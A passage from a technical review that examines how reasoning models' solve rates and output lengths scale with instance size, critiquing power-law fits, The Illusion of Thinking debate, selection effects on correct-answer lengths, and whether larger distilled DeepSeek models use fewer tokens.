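β is a slope through only five models, however many runs go into the curves, and on index lookup those points don't lie near a line. With the shared floor, which predicts slightly better on this task, the decay scales at temperature 0.6 are 75, 202, 615, 287 and 679. The 32-billion-parameter model has less than half the decay scale of the 14-billion-parameter model, although both have the same teacher and the same kind of base model. The same drop appears at temperatures 0.4 and 0.8, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Some property other than size must be affecting the result, but one model at each size isn't enough to identify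 it.

The shared-floor values on brackets are unstable in a different way. The 14-billion-parameter model's decay scale is 244 at temperature 0.4, 390 at 0.6 and 44 at 0.8. A ninefold drop over such a small change in temperature more likely comes from a badly fitting floor than from a real loss of ability.

Addition still gives the strongest evidence for the power law. The five decay scales rise in order, the deviations are small, and the choice of floor changes β only from 0.69 to 0.58. The other tasks support the weaker conclusion that larger models usually do better, by an amount that depends on the task and on how the fit handles guessing.

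### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Laber and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the decline seems to vary between experiments, and cite several earlier studies, including GSM-Infinite. In the most disputed of these, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that reasoning models' solve rates collapse to almost zero beyond a certain instance size rather than declining smoothly.

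They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

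The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1, the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o3-mini, and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model that Laber and colleagues also tested. Each model attempted each instance size 25 times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning models solved more. On hard puzzles, both scored about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt hardly changed the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed in either Tower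 of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

The number of thinking tokens first rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below the token limit. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how models scale up their reasoning.

The collapse by itself is compatible with a constant error rate per move. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and an error rate of 0.67% per move would produce that figure. The same error rate would give solve rates of 43% at seven disks, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten. A model with a true solve rate of 3% has a better than 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts, so a score of zero at nine disks doesn't require a new kind of failure.

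The position of the first wrong move is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. If every move had the same chance of error, the first error should come at about the same point in any puzzle long enough to contain it. Claude's first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, but sometimes before move 50 with twelve. With 25 attempts per size, this could partly be noise, but Shojaee and colleagues found similar inconsistency in other models.

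The error rate per move also differs greatly between puzzles. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The number of possible positions can't explain this, because River Crossing has fewer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 2^(2n+1) River Crossing states for n pairs before removing the unsafe ones, or 128 for three pairs. Eight disks on three pegs have 3^8, or 6,561, legal arrangements. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer in the training data.

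### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, raised two objections that led to changes in the experiment.

One objection concerned output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model could write out the larger solution within 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks in their revised version. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some of the failures and part of the fall in thinking tokens, but it can't account for an illegal move at step 40.

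Lawsen's other objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across, and the original study counted attempts at those puzzles as failures. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, so the early failure remains after the invalid data is removed.

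In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single output is an unlikely cause. When two copies of the model took turns, the results were worse from four disks on, and the pair often moved disks back and forth without progress.

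Splitting the task doesn't rule out accumulating errors, though, because all 255 moves still have to be right whether the model writes them in one answer or in fifty. Splitting would help only if shorter requests lowered the error rate per move.

Their River Crossing results are stronger evidence against a size threshold. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those puzzles are small but allow very few valid sequences of moves. Hardness therefore does not always increase with the number of pairs, and a curve fitted against that number would have no clear meaning.

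Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They did very well in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm numbers. Shojaee and colleagues had already shown that models can fail even when the prompt includes the procedure. So a model can know an algorithm and still make a mistake when it writes out hundreds of steps.

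Lawsen calculates that if each token is right with probability 0.9999, a 10,000-token answer is entirely right about 37% of the time. At 0.999, it is entirely right less than 0.005% of the time. Lawsen says others have made this argument too confidently, because it assumes that a model can't recognise its limits and adapt.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also argue that artifacts of the experiment confound the conclusion.

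Shojaee and colleagues respond to the error-accumulation argument by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, and they conclude that random sampling over a long sequence isn't the main cause. The experiment rules out unlucky draws, but a model can also make mistakes when its most likely token is wrong, and temperature zero doesn't prevent those mistakes. Low temperatures also make many reasoning models loop, which could explain the earlier collapse.

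The replies weaken the experiment's interpretation, but its main observation stands: 2025 reasoning models failed at fairly short procedures they could describe perfectly well. An ordinary exponential decline in solve rate looks like a sharp drop when plotted against the number of disks, because each added disk doubles the work. The unsolvable puzzles also show how easily an experimenter can create a collapse by accident. The eight-disk threshold describes the 2025 models in this dispute, not the models of late 2026.

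### A plateau before the fall

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also attribute failures on long tasks to accumulated errors, but they propose a different shape for the curve. They report that the formula for independent errors per output token doesn't fit their data well. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention build up over the whole text, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Errors at different tokens are therefore related, because they come from the same slightly wrong attention pattern.

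Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it reduces to

solve rate = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. For short tasks, the solve rate stays very close to 100%. For long ones, it falls as 1/c², a power law. The table compares this curve with an exponential, both set to reach 50% at a length of 100.

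| Length | Exponential | Raju and Netrapalli's curve, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the tasks well. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at ten and asked the model to write the first c moves, following an algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy fell with c along the predicted curve. They take this as evidence that the collapse in accuracy comes from small random errors and not from a failure of reasoning.

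The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two long numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer, so they rewrote the prompt to force a single method, and the formula then fitted. Smooth curves may therefore fit addition results poorly, because a change of method could produce a bump unrelated to capability.

The good fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism behind it. The formula assumes that attention errors reinforce one another as the text gets longer, but Raju and Netrapalli found that a version assuming unrelated errors fits about as well. They chose the first version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

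Laber and colleagues compare two exponentials but never test an exponential against a curve with a plateau. Their data could probably show which fits better. The 70-billion-parameter model solves half of its additions at n = 252, so at around n = 125 an exponential predicts about 71% and the plateau curve about 94%. With 100 instances at each size, sampling error is too small to hide that gap. The plots of the addition data follow the exponential closely, which is evidence for it. But Laber and colleagues use long lists of small numbers, while Raju and Netrapalli use pairs of long numbers, so each shape could be right for its own task.

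### Do solve rates multiply?

If errors are independent, a model that solves one question 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time should solve both together 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. This prediction can be checked without measuring hardness. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 250 pairs of MATH-500 questions, each pair drawn from two different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. They gave the model each question alone, then both in one prompt.

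For each model, they took the average gap between the logarithm of its solve rate on the combined question and the logarithm predicted by multiplication, then divided it by the average size of the predicted logarithm. A score of 0 means the solve rates multiply exactly, and a score of 1 means the typical gap is as large as the prediction. In the example above, a gap that large would mean an actual solve rate of 31% or 100% instead of the predicted 56%.

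All 11 models scored far from 0, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.49. Among the distilled DeepSeek models, the Qwen versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 2.37, 1.17 and 1.31. Larger models didn't reliably do better. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.90 and an 80-billion-parameter model scored 1.49. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models don't follow the law.

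Part of this failure is probably measurement noise, because Zhang and colleagues estimated each solve rate from eight answers. If a model followed the law exactly, solving each question 90% of the time and both 81% of the time, noise from sampling eight answers per question would alone give it a score of about 0.9. Scores of 0.5 to 0.9 are therefore weak evidence about whether solve rates multiply. The scores around 2 are harder to explain by noise, but if none of a question's eight answers is correct, the logarithm of its solve rate is undefined and the score depends on how the calculation treats zeros.

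The experiment also gave combined questions the same 20,480-token limit as single ones. A model that needs 12,000 tokens per question could solve both separately but run out of tokens when they are combined, which would break the multiplication rule even if its error rate stayed the same.

In the same study, solve rates fell steadily as Zhang and colleagues repeated an update more times within a question. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the logarithm of the solve rate ranged from −0.87 to −0.98. A rank correlation measures only how consistently the solve rate falls, so an exponential, a straight line, or a plateau followed by a drop could all produce these values.

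## Fitting output length against instance size

Laber and colleagues fit output length against instance size using the token counts of correct answers from the 72,000 runs behind the solve-rate curves. On all four tasks, correct answers get longer as instances grow, but less than proportionally. This could be because models do some steps without writing them down, because every answer includes a fixed amount of text, or because the fit leaves out failed runs.

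### The power-law fit

For each model and instance size, Laber and colleagues average the output lengths of the correct answers. Sizes at which a model solved none of its 100 instances drop out. They then fit

ℓ = A × (n/ñ)^α

where ℓ is the average length and ñ is the geometric mean of the twelve instance sizes, about 118. Dividing by ñ doesn't change the exponent α. It only means that A is the output length at n = 118, and not at the meaningless size n = 1.

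These are the exponents at temperature 0.6.

| Task | α across the five models | Doubling n multiplies length by |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.47 to 0.80 | 1.39 to 1.74 |
| Brackets | 0.56 to 0.61 | 1.47 to 1.53 |
| Index | 0.52 to 0.57 | 1.43 to 1.48 |
| Parity | 0.45 to 0.70 | 1.37 to 1.62 |

Across all tasks, models, temperatures and versions of the fit, α ranges from 0.41 to 0.89. Doubling the instance size therefore multiplies the output length by 1.33 to 1.85, and going from 100 entries to 500 multiplies it by 1.9 to 4.2.

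Some of these exponents are much better measured than others. The fit gives each average length a margin of error based on the spread of the lengths and the number of correct answers, plus an extra margin shared by all five models. This formula fails when there is only one correct answer, because a single length has no spread. Its calculated sampling error is then zero, and it gets at least as much weight as an average over 100 answers. On addition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no lists of 100 or more numbers, so a few lucky runs could strongly affect its exponent. That exponent is 0.75 in one version of the fit and 0.87 in the other, while the other four models' exponents change by at most 0.02.

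The fitted exponents are mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 for easy and hard tasks alike, although BAPO suggests much slower growth on parity and index lookup than on addition and brackets. GPT-5.2 showed that kind of contrast between the easy and hard tasks of Tomlinson and colleagues. The distilled models may work through the list entry by entry whether or not the task requires it. At n = 118, they use between 1,800 and 4,700 tokens to look up a single entry.

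### Steps that don't appear in the text

If a model wrote out every addition in about the same number of tokens, α would be 1. Laber and colleagues call the lower values "somewhat surprising" and suggest that tokens don't translate directly into steps, because a model could add several numbers at once without writing the intermediate sums.

Recent models can do several steps silently. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off, ten solved examples in the prompt and an instruction to answer immediately. On the product of two four-digit numbers, which takes 16 single-digit multiplications plus the additions on paper, Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and GPT-5.2 only 33.2%. On problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, GPT-5.5 got 99.8%, but Gemini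 3 Flash fell to 51.0% and Qwen3.5-397B to 18.9%. The ability therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and success at silent multiplication is weak evidence that a model can silently add a column of numbers. The distilled DeepSeek models are also older than these 13 and mostly far smaller.

Silent steps alone wouldn't lower the exponent, though. If a model always adds three numbers per written step, its chain is a third as long at every instance size, which reduces A but leaves α at 1. For α to fall below 1, the model has to add more numbers per written step as the instance grows. With α = 0.7, it would have to add twice as many per written step at n = 500 as at n = 50. A model might well do this, for instance by writing out every sum on a short list and adding numbers in groups on a long one, but nobody has checked the chains for it.

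The output lengths give another reason for doubt. On addition, the fitted curve for the 70-billion-parameter model gives about 84 tokens per list entry at n = 100 and about 36 at n = 500. A line such as "24950 + 73 = 25023" takes around ten tokens, so even on the longest lists the output is long enough to include every addition three times. The model may therefore not be skipping any steps. It could instead be writing less of the other text, such as restating the problem, planning and checking.

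### Fixed overhead

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of introduction and checking on every instance, plus exactly 20 tokens per entry:

output length = 1,000 + 20n

This growth is linear, with nothing skipped, but a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes over the experiment's twelve sizes gives an exponent of about 0.46. With 50 tokens per entry instead of 20, the exponent is 0.61. Both values are typical of the fitted exponents.

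The smallest sizes cause most of this effect. On a logarithmic axis, n = 2 and n = 10 are far from the other ten sizes, so they have the most influence on the slope, and a fixed overhead makes up nearly all of the text at those sizes. Refitting without them would be an easy test. A true power law would keep the same exponent, but in the first example the exponent rises from 0.46 to 0.75 when the two smallest sizes are left out. Another test would be to fit a straight line with a constant term, which also has two parameters for each model, and compare the errors. Laber and colleagues compare two versions of the power law but don't test any other form.

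Filler phrases probably aren't a large part of the overhead. When Zhang and colleagues removed isolated hedges such as "Hmm", empty phrases and duplicate sentences from the chains of two distilled models, 86% of the tokens remained for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 7-billion-parameter one. However, their rules wouldn't catch a model solving the whole problem a second time to check it, and such checks could be much longer.

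There is also evidence of sublinear growth on CogniLoad, the puzzles about people and their changing attributes. To measure whether tokens per unit of work change with the workload, Kaiser and colleagues divide the average output length by the product of the average workload and the average tokens per unit of work. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on a puzzle with a workload of 50 and 4,000 on one with a workload of 200. That is 40 and 20 tokens per unit, or 30 on average. The average workload is 125 and the average length is 3,000, so the ratio is 3,000 / (125 × 30) = 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that tokens per unit don't depend on the workload, and a ratio below 1 means that they fall on larger puzzles.

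All 25 models have ratios below 1, from 0.24 for the smallest distilled DeepSeek model to 0.60 for o3, so the pattern isn't limited to the distilled models or the four simple tasks. But a fixed overhead would also produce this pattern, as would the 32,768-token limit, which shortens the longest chains. The ratio isn't an exponent and depends on the mix of puzzle sizes in the benchmark, so it can't be compared with Laber and colleagues' values of α.

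### What happens when only correct answers count

The average length of correct answers can be well below the average length of all answers. Take an invented model that writes chains of 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens on instances of the same size, each with equal probability. The average is 6,000. Suppose that errors strike at random, so that a chain survives without one with probability e^(−tokens/5,000). The chances of surviving are 67%, 30% and 14%, and the average length of the correct answers is

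(0.67 × 2,000 + 0.30 × 6,000 + 0.14 × 10,000) / (0.67 + 0.30 + 0.14) ≈ 4,070 tokens

if the chances are not rounded first. The correct answers are a third shorter than the typical answer because long chains have more chances to go wrong.

The bias is larger for weaker models. In this table, every model writes outputs of the same three lengths, and only the average number of tokens between errors differs.

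| Tokens per error | Solve rate | Average correct answer | Average wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 75% | 5,470 | 7,600 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 4,070 | 7,130 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 2,600 | 6,560 |

Judged by correct answers alone, the weakest model looks the most economical, although all three write exactly the same amount.

The bias also grows with instance size, which lowers the fitted exponent. If the instance doubles and every chain doubles with it, to 4,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens, the true average rises from 6,000 to 12,000, an exponent of 1. For the model with an error every 5,000 tokens, the average length of correct answers rises only from 4,070 to 5,820, a factor of 1.43, which gives an exponent of 0.52.

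Selection could therefore in principle explain the whole gap between 1 and the measured exponents, but only if two assumptions in the example hold. First, chain lengths must vary a lot between runs at the same instance size, because selection has no effect if every chain is equally long. Second, longer chains must fail more often. If the extra length comes from checking that catches mistakes, longer chains would be more reliable and the bias would be reversed. Lee, Che and Peng found something like this for short answers, which were mostly wrong below a minimum length.

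Lucky guesses weaken the effect. If the model in the example guesses on a yes-or-no question whenever its chain has gone wrong, half of those chains count as correct, and the average length of a correct answer rises from 4,070 to 5,480 tokens. This selection should therefore distort the bracket and parity results less than the addition and index lookup results, except for models that often fail to give an answer.

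Laber and colleagues leave the effect of selecting correct answers to future work. Because they recorded the length of every run, they could already do a first check by plotting the average length of all finished runs at each instance size next to the average for correct runs, to see how much they differ. In the example, the average over all finished runs would be the true 6,000.

### Wrong answers are usually longer

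Kaiser and colleagues compared the lengths of right and wrong answers on CogniLoad, after removing runs that hit the token limit. Wrong answers were longer for 20 of the 25 models, and 23% longer on average. GPT-5 averaged 6,370 tokens when right and 11,856 when wrong, 86% more. For o3, the gap was 67%. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave shorter answers when wrong.

The example produces gaps of this size, but the match doesn't prove that selection is at work, because the comparison pools puzzles of every size and difficulty. Harder puzzles need longer chains and also cause more errors, so wrong answers would be longer on average even if length and correctness were unrelated among equally hard puzzles. Only a comparison at a fixed size and difficulty would separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty.

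The figures for four of the distilled DeepSeek models also don't fit the simple example:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Solve rate on CogniLoad | Extra length of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19% | 5% |
| 7 | 26% | 12% |
| 32 | 51% | 38% |
| 70 | 58% | 25% |

The weakest model here has the smallest gap in length between right and wrong answers, whereas in the example the weakest model has the largest. Many of the small models' correct answers may be guesses, which can be right after a chain of any length. Alternatively, the length of their chains may depend more on rambling than on the puzzle. In either case, the bias in the small models' average lengths may be smaller than the example suggests, and correcting the exponents with a formula that assumes random errors would be a mistake.

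Kaiser and colleagues made the comparison for a different reason, to test whether tokens per unit of work fall on large puzzles because models give up. If that were the main cause, wrong answers should be short. Most models write more when they fail, so giving up can't be the only explanation.

### The compute law

Zhang and colleagues start from how length ought to grow in an ideal model. Their "compute law" says that the expected number of reasoning tokens is

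C = a × κ + overhead

where κ is the number of steps in the shortest correct solution, a is a constant for each model, and the overhead grows more slowly than κ. On a large enough problem, the overhead hardly matters and length is proportional to steps. On small ones it can dominate, so the law is compatible with a fitted exponent below 1 over a limited range.

Because κ is usually impossible to compute, Zhang and colleagues test two properties that together imply the law: questions with more steps take at least as many tokens, and the lengths of unrelated questions add up. Let f(κ) be the number of tokens for a question with κ steps, ignoring the overhead. Two unrelated 6-step questions asked together have 12 steps and take 2 × f(6) tokens. Three unrelated 4-step questions also have 12 steps and take 3 × f(4) tokens. By the first property, questions with equal steps take equal tokens, so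 2 × f(6) = 3 × f(4), which means f(6)/6 = f(4)/4. The same argument works for any pair of step counts, so tokens per step are constant.

To test the first property, they ran 11 models eight times on each of the 1,200 questions that repeat an update between 1 and 30 times. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average number of tokens was at least 0.967 for ten of the models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, it was 0.875 overall, 0.151 on code questions and −0.346 on language questions, where the model tended to write less as the questions got longer.

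These near-perfect correlations support the law less strongly than they appear to, because an exponent of 0.5 would produce them as easily as an exponent of 1. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the lengths for each question and averaged over 40 questions before computing the overall figure, which smooths out much of the variation. Fitting length against the number of repetitions would have tested the law directly, at least for seed questions without shortcuts.

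Zhang and colleagues tested the second property on the 250 pairs of unrelated MATH-500 questions, comparing the output length for each combined question with the sum of the lengths for the two questions asked separately. The average gap ranged from 32% to 53% of the predicted length across models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the largest gap, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 34%, was no better than several small open models. The researchers conclude that output lengths are not additive in current models.

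Some of this gap must be noise, because each length is an average over eight runs. If runs on one question typically differ from their mean by 50%, sampling alone would produce a gap of about 17%. Sublinear growth would also produce a gap. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.6, a question with twice the steps takes 1.52 times the tokens, 24% less than double. Noise and sublinear growth together could therefore account for most of the observed gaps. If so, the combined questions should mostly be shorter than the sums, but the average gap can't show whether they are, because it ignores direction.

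In the paper's most striking example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a longer chain for a squaring question than for the same squaring with a sum added. It was also right less often on the squaring alone (38% against 50%), but that gap is a single answer out of eight, so it means little. The length difference is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one question that the paper picked as an illustration.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that training can change the relationship between output length and hardness. They generated several correct chains for each question in a pair and for the combined question, then picked one chain for each of the three so that the lengths came as close as possible to adding up. They trained four small models on about 3,900 such examples. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average gap fell from 53% to 31%, and the rank correlation on code questions rose from 0.151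 to 0.914. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training on correct chains picked at random. Exponents measured on one family of models may therefore not carry over to a family with different training data.

### The Tents puzzle

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tests whether output length grows linearly with instance size on the Tents puzzle, which takes more than a single pass through a list. The player gets a grid with trees in it and has to place one tent next to each tree. Tents can't touch, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge give the count of tents in each row and column. The paper measures hardness by the number of cells, so a 10 × 10 grid has size 100. A known algorithm solves the easy version in time proportional to the size.

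Four reasoning models from late 2024 or early 2025 attempted the puzzle: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. None solved a grid larger than size 100. Among solved puzzles, the token counts of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rose roughly linearly with size. The slopes were similar, although DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens throughout. QwQ solved few of the larger grids, and its token count was less closely related to size.

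This result is compatible with the exponents below 1. The straight lines have a constant term that allows for a fixed overhead, and the power law doesn't. The solved sizes also cover a much narrower range than the 2 to 500 of the other experiment. Since Estermann and Wattenhofer fitted only solved puzzles, their slopes could be too low for the same reason as the exponents.

Across all of o3-mini's attempts, including failures, token use rose up to a size of about 100, then fell on larger grids. The paper suggests a "frustration" effect, in which more complexity no longer leads to more reasoning. The other models didn't show this effect. The peak comes at about the size where o3-mini stops solving puzzles, so the falling part consists entirely of failures and wouldn't appear in a curve for correct answers.

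Token use also declined in *The Illusion of Thinking*, but this doesn't always happen. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest for GPT-5, and from 76.2% to zero for DeepSeek V3.2. Average output lengths still rose, from about 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to about 20,000–61,000 on the hardest.

### Giving up or hitting a limit

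Average output length can fall with instance size because a model quits more often, even if the runs that keep working get longer. Suppose a model uses 100 tokens per entry when it works through a problem, but sometimes quits after 2,000 tokens. If it quits 10% of the time at n = 100, 50% at n = 200 and 90% at n = 300, its average length is 9,200, then 11,000, then 4,800 tokens. A histogram of lengths at each size would show the short and long runs as two separate groups.

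A failed run on a large instance can end in several ways, and the logs usually distinguish them:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length equals the token cap, no answer | The run hit the limit | Look for loops, then raise the cap |
| The run stops far below the length predicted from solved sizes | The model gave up or guessed | Read the endings and raise the effort setting |
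| The run finishes near the predicted length with a wrong answer | An error along the way | Find the first wrong step |

The prediction in the table has to come from sizes that the model solves reliably, because selection makes the curve too low elsewhere.

Raising the cap helps only if the unfinished runs were making progress. Kaiser and colleagues examined the last stretch of every run that their limit cut off. On CogniLoad, which had 7,568 such runs, repeated four-token sequences made up about half of that stretch on average, and about 78% of it overlapped with the puzzle text. On GSM8K and ProofWriter, a benchmark of logical proofs, less than 10% of the stretch was repetition. Many of the CogniLoad runs were probably stuck, but a model that copied out the puzzle statements while working would also score high on both measures, because the statements resemble one another. The highest cutoff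 rate was 85.9%, for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles.

Giving up is harder to detect in closed models because their chains of thought are often hidden, but the effort setting offers an indirect test. When Estermann and Wattenhofer set o3-mini to higher effort on the Tents puzzle, its token use rose more steeply with grid size, and high effort let it solve grids up to 10 × 10. It also used more tokens on small puzzles it could already solve at lower settings. If the peak in token use moved to larger grids at higher effort, the model was probably stopping because of how long it had learned to keep trying, whereas if the peak stayed at the same size, the puzzle would be the more likely cause. Estermann and Wattenhofer report the slope at each setting but not whether the peak moved.

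Training can also impose a length limit that doesn't appear in any setting. The distilled DeepSeek models may tend to end their output before 32,768 tokens, the longest sequence in their training. These runs would count as finished, and their lengths would cluster well below the cap. On addition, the fitted curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches 32,768 tokens at a little over 300 entries, where the model gives almost no correct answers to measure.

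## Testing whether larger models use fewer tokens

A larger model could save tokens by making fewer mistakes that it then has to repair, or by doing more of the work silently in each step. To see whether the distilled DeepSeek models do this, Laber and colleagues fit one more power law, this time to the prefactors of their length curves:

A = C × N^γ

A is a model's fitted output length on correct answers at an instance size of about 118, and N is its number of parameters. If larger models use fewer tokens, γ is negative. With γ = −0.5, for example, doubling the parameters would cut the output length by 29%.

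### What five models can rule out

These are the estimates at temperature 0.6. The last column converts each interval into the 70-billion-parameter model's output relative to that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Task | γ | 95% interval | 70B output as a multiple of 1.5B output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.07 | −0.50 to 0.41 | 0.15 to 4.8 |
| Brackets | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.9 to 2.6 |
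| Index | −0.03 | −0.32 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 2.6 |
| Parity | −0.15 | −0.50 to 0.21 | 0.15 to 2.2 |

All four estimates are close to zero, and Laber and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that larger models are more token-efficient. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that larger models aren't more efficient. On addition, the interval includes both a sevenfold saving and a nearly fivefold increase in token use. Only the bracket result is precise enough to rule out a large saving.

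The intervals are wide because the prefactors jump around:

| Task | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 15,319 | 3,301 | 11,628 | 4,468 | 9,031 |
| Brackets | 3,919 | 4,168 | 5,346 | 5,189 | 6,129 |
| Index | 4,720 | 1,820 | 3,544 | 2,171 | 4,372 |
| Parity | 8,285 | 4,890 | 6,480 | 1,444 | 7,653 |

The interval for addition is probably still too narrow. Under the prior, models deviate from the trend by about 20% on average, but the fit gives a typical deviation of about 67%. A prior that far below the data pulls the estimated scatter down, which understates the uncertainty in γ. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the five addition prefactors gives a slope of −0.13, with a 95% margin of about ±0.77, so five models with this much scatter constrain γ only weakly.

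Laber and colleagues also test whether larger models save tokens through a smaller exponent α, which would make their output grow more slowly as instances get larger. On addition, α seems to shrink by about 8% per doubling of the parameters, but the interval includes zero. The change is smaller on the other tasks. The addition estimate also relies on the two least comparable models: the smallest, which has very few correct answers on long lists, and the Llama model, which has a different tokenizer.

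### The zigzag

On addition, index lookup and parity, output length falls as models grow from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, rises at 14 billion, falls at 32 billion and rises again at 70 billion. The same pattern appears at the other two temperatures, with one small exception on parity, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause.

Both falls happen between models with the same kind of base model, and both rises happen where the base changes. So the changes of base model could be hiding a downward slope. Fitting one slope with a separate level for each kind of base gives a γ of about −1.0 on addition, −0.6 on index lookup, −0.7 on parity and 0.0 on brackets. That would mean larger models use far fewer tokens on three of the four tasks.

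This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on two steps in model size. The addition figure is especially shaky because the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves only about 1% of lists with 118 numbers, so its prefactor is mostly an extrapolation from shorter lists. Some evidence also suggests that the base model matters less than this explanation requires. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student on two other sets of questions, and their output lengths differed by only about 12% on easy questions and 6% on hard ones. If switching from Qwen to Llama has so little effect in general, it can't explain why output on addition doubles between 32 and 70 billion parameters.

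The first fall also appears in *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students on MATH-500, a set of problems with five levels of difficulty. The token counts are averages over all answers, right and wrong.

| MATH-500 level | 1.5B tokens | 7B tokens | Saving | 1.5B solve rate | 7B solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,199 | 948 | 21% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
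| 2 | 1,724 | 1,306 | 24% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 2,530 | 1,815 | 28% | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 4,006 | 2,800 | 30% | 79.4% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 6,830 | 4,449 | 35% | 71.0% | 84.8% |

On AIME 2024, the larger model used 49% fewer tokens (7,266 against 14,195). Part of the growing gap must come from failures, because the smaller model fails more often on hard problems and failed chains tend to be long. But at level 2 the two models solve almost the same share of problems and the larger one still uses 24% fewer tokens, so within this pair the larger model does seem to be more concise. The null result depends on the results above 7 billion parameters.

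### Other model families

Three studies allow the same comparison in other model families. Each exponent in this table is calculated from the smallest and largest models in its row, with size measured in total parameters.

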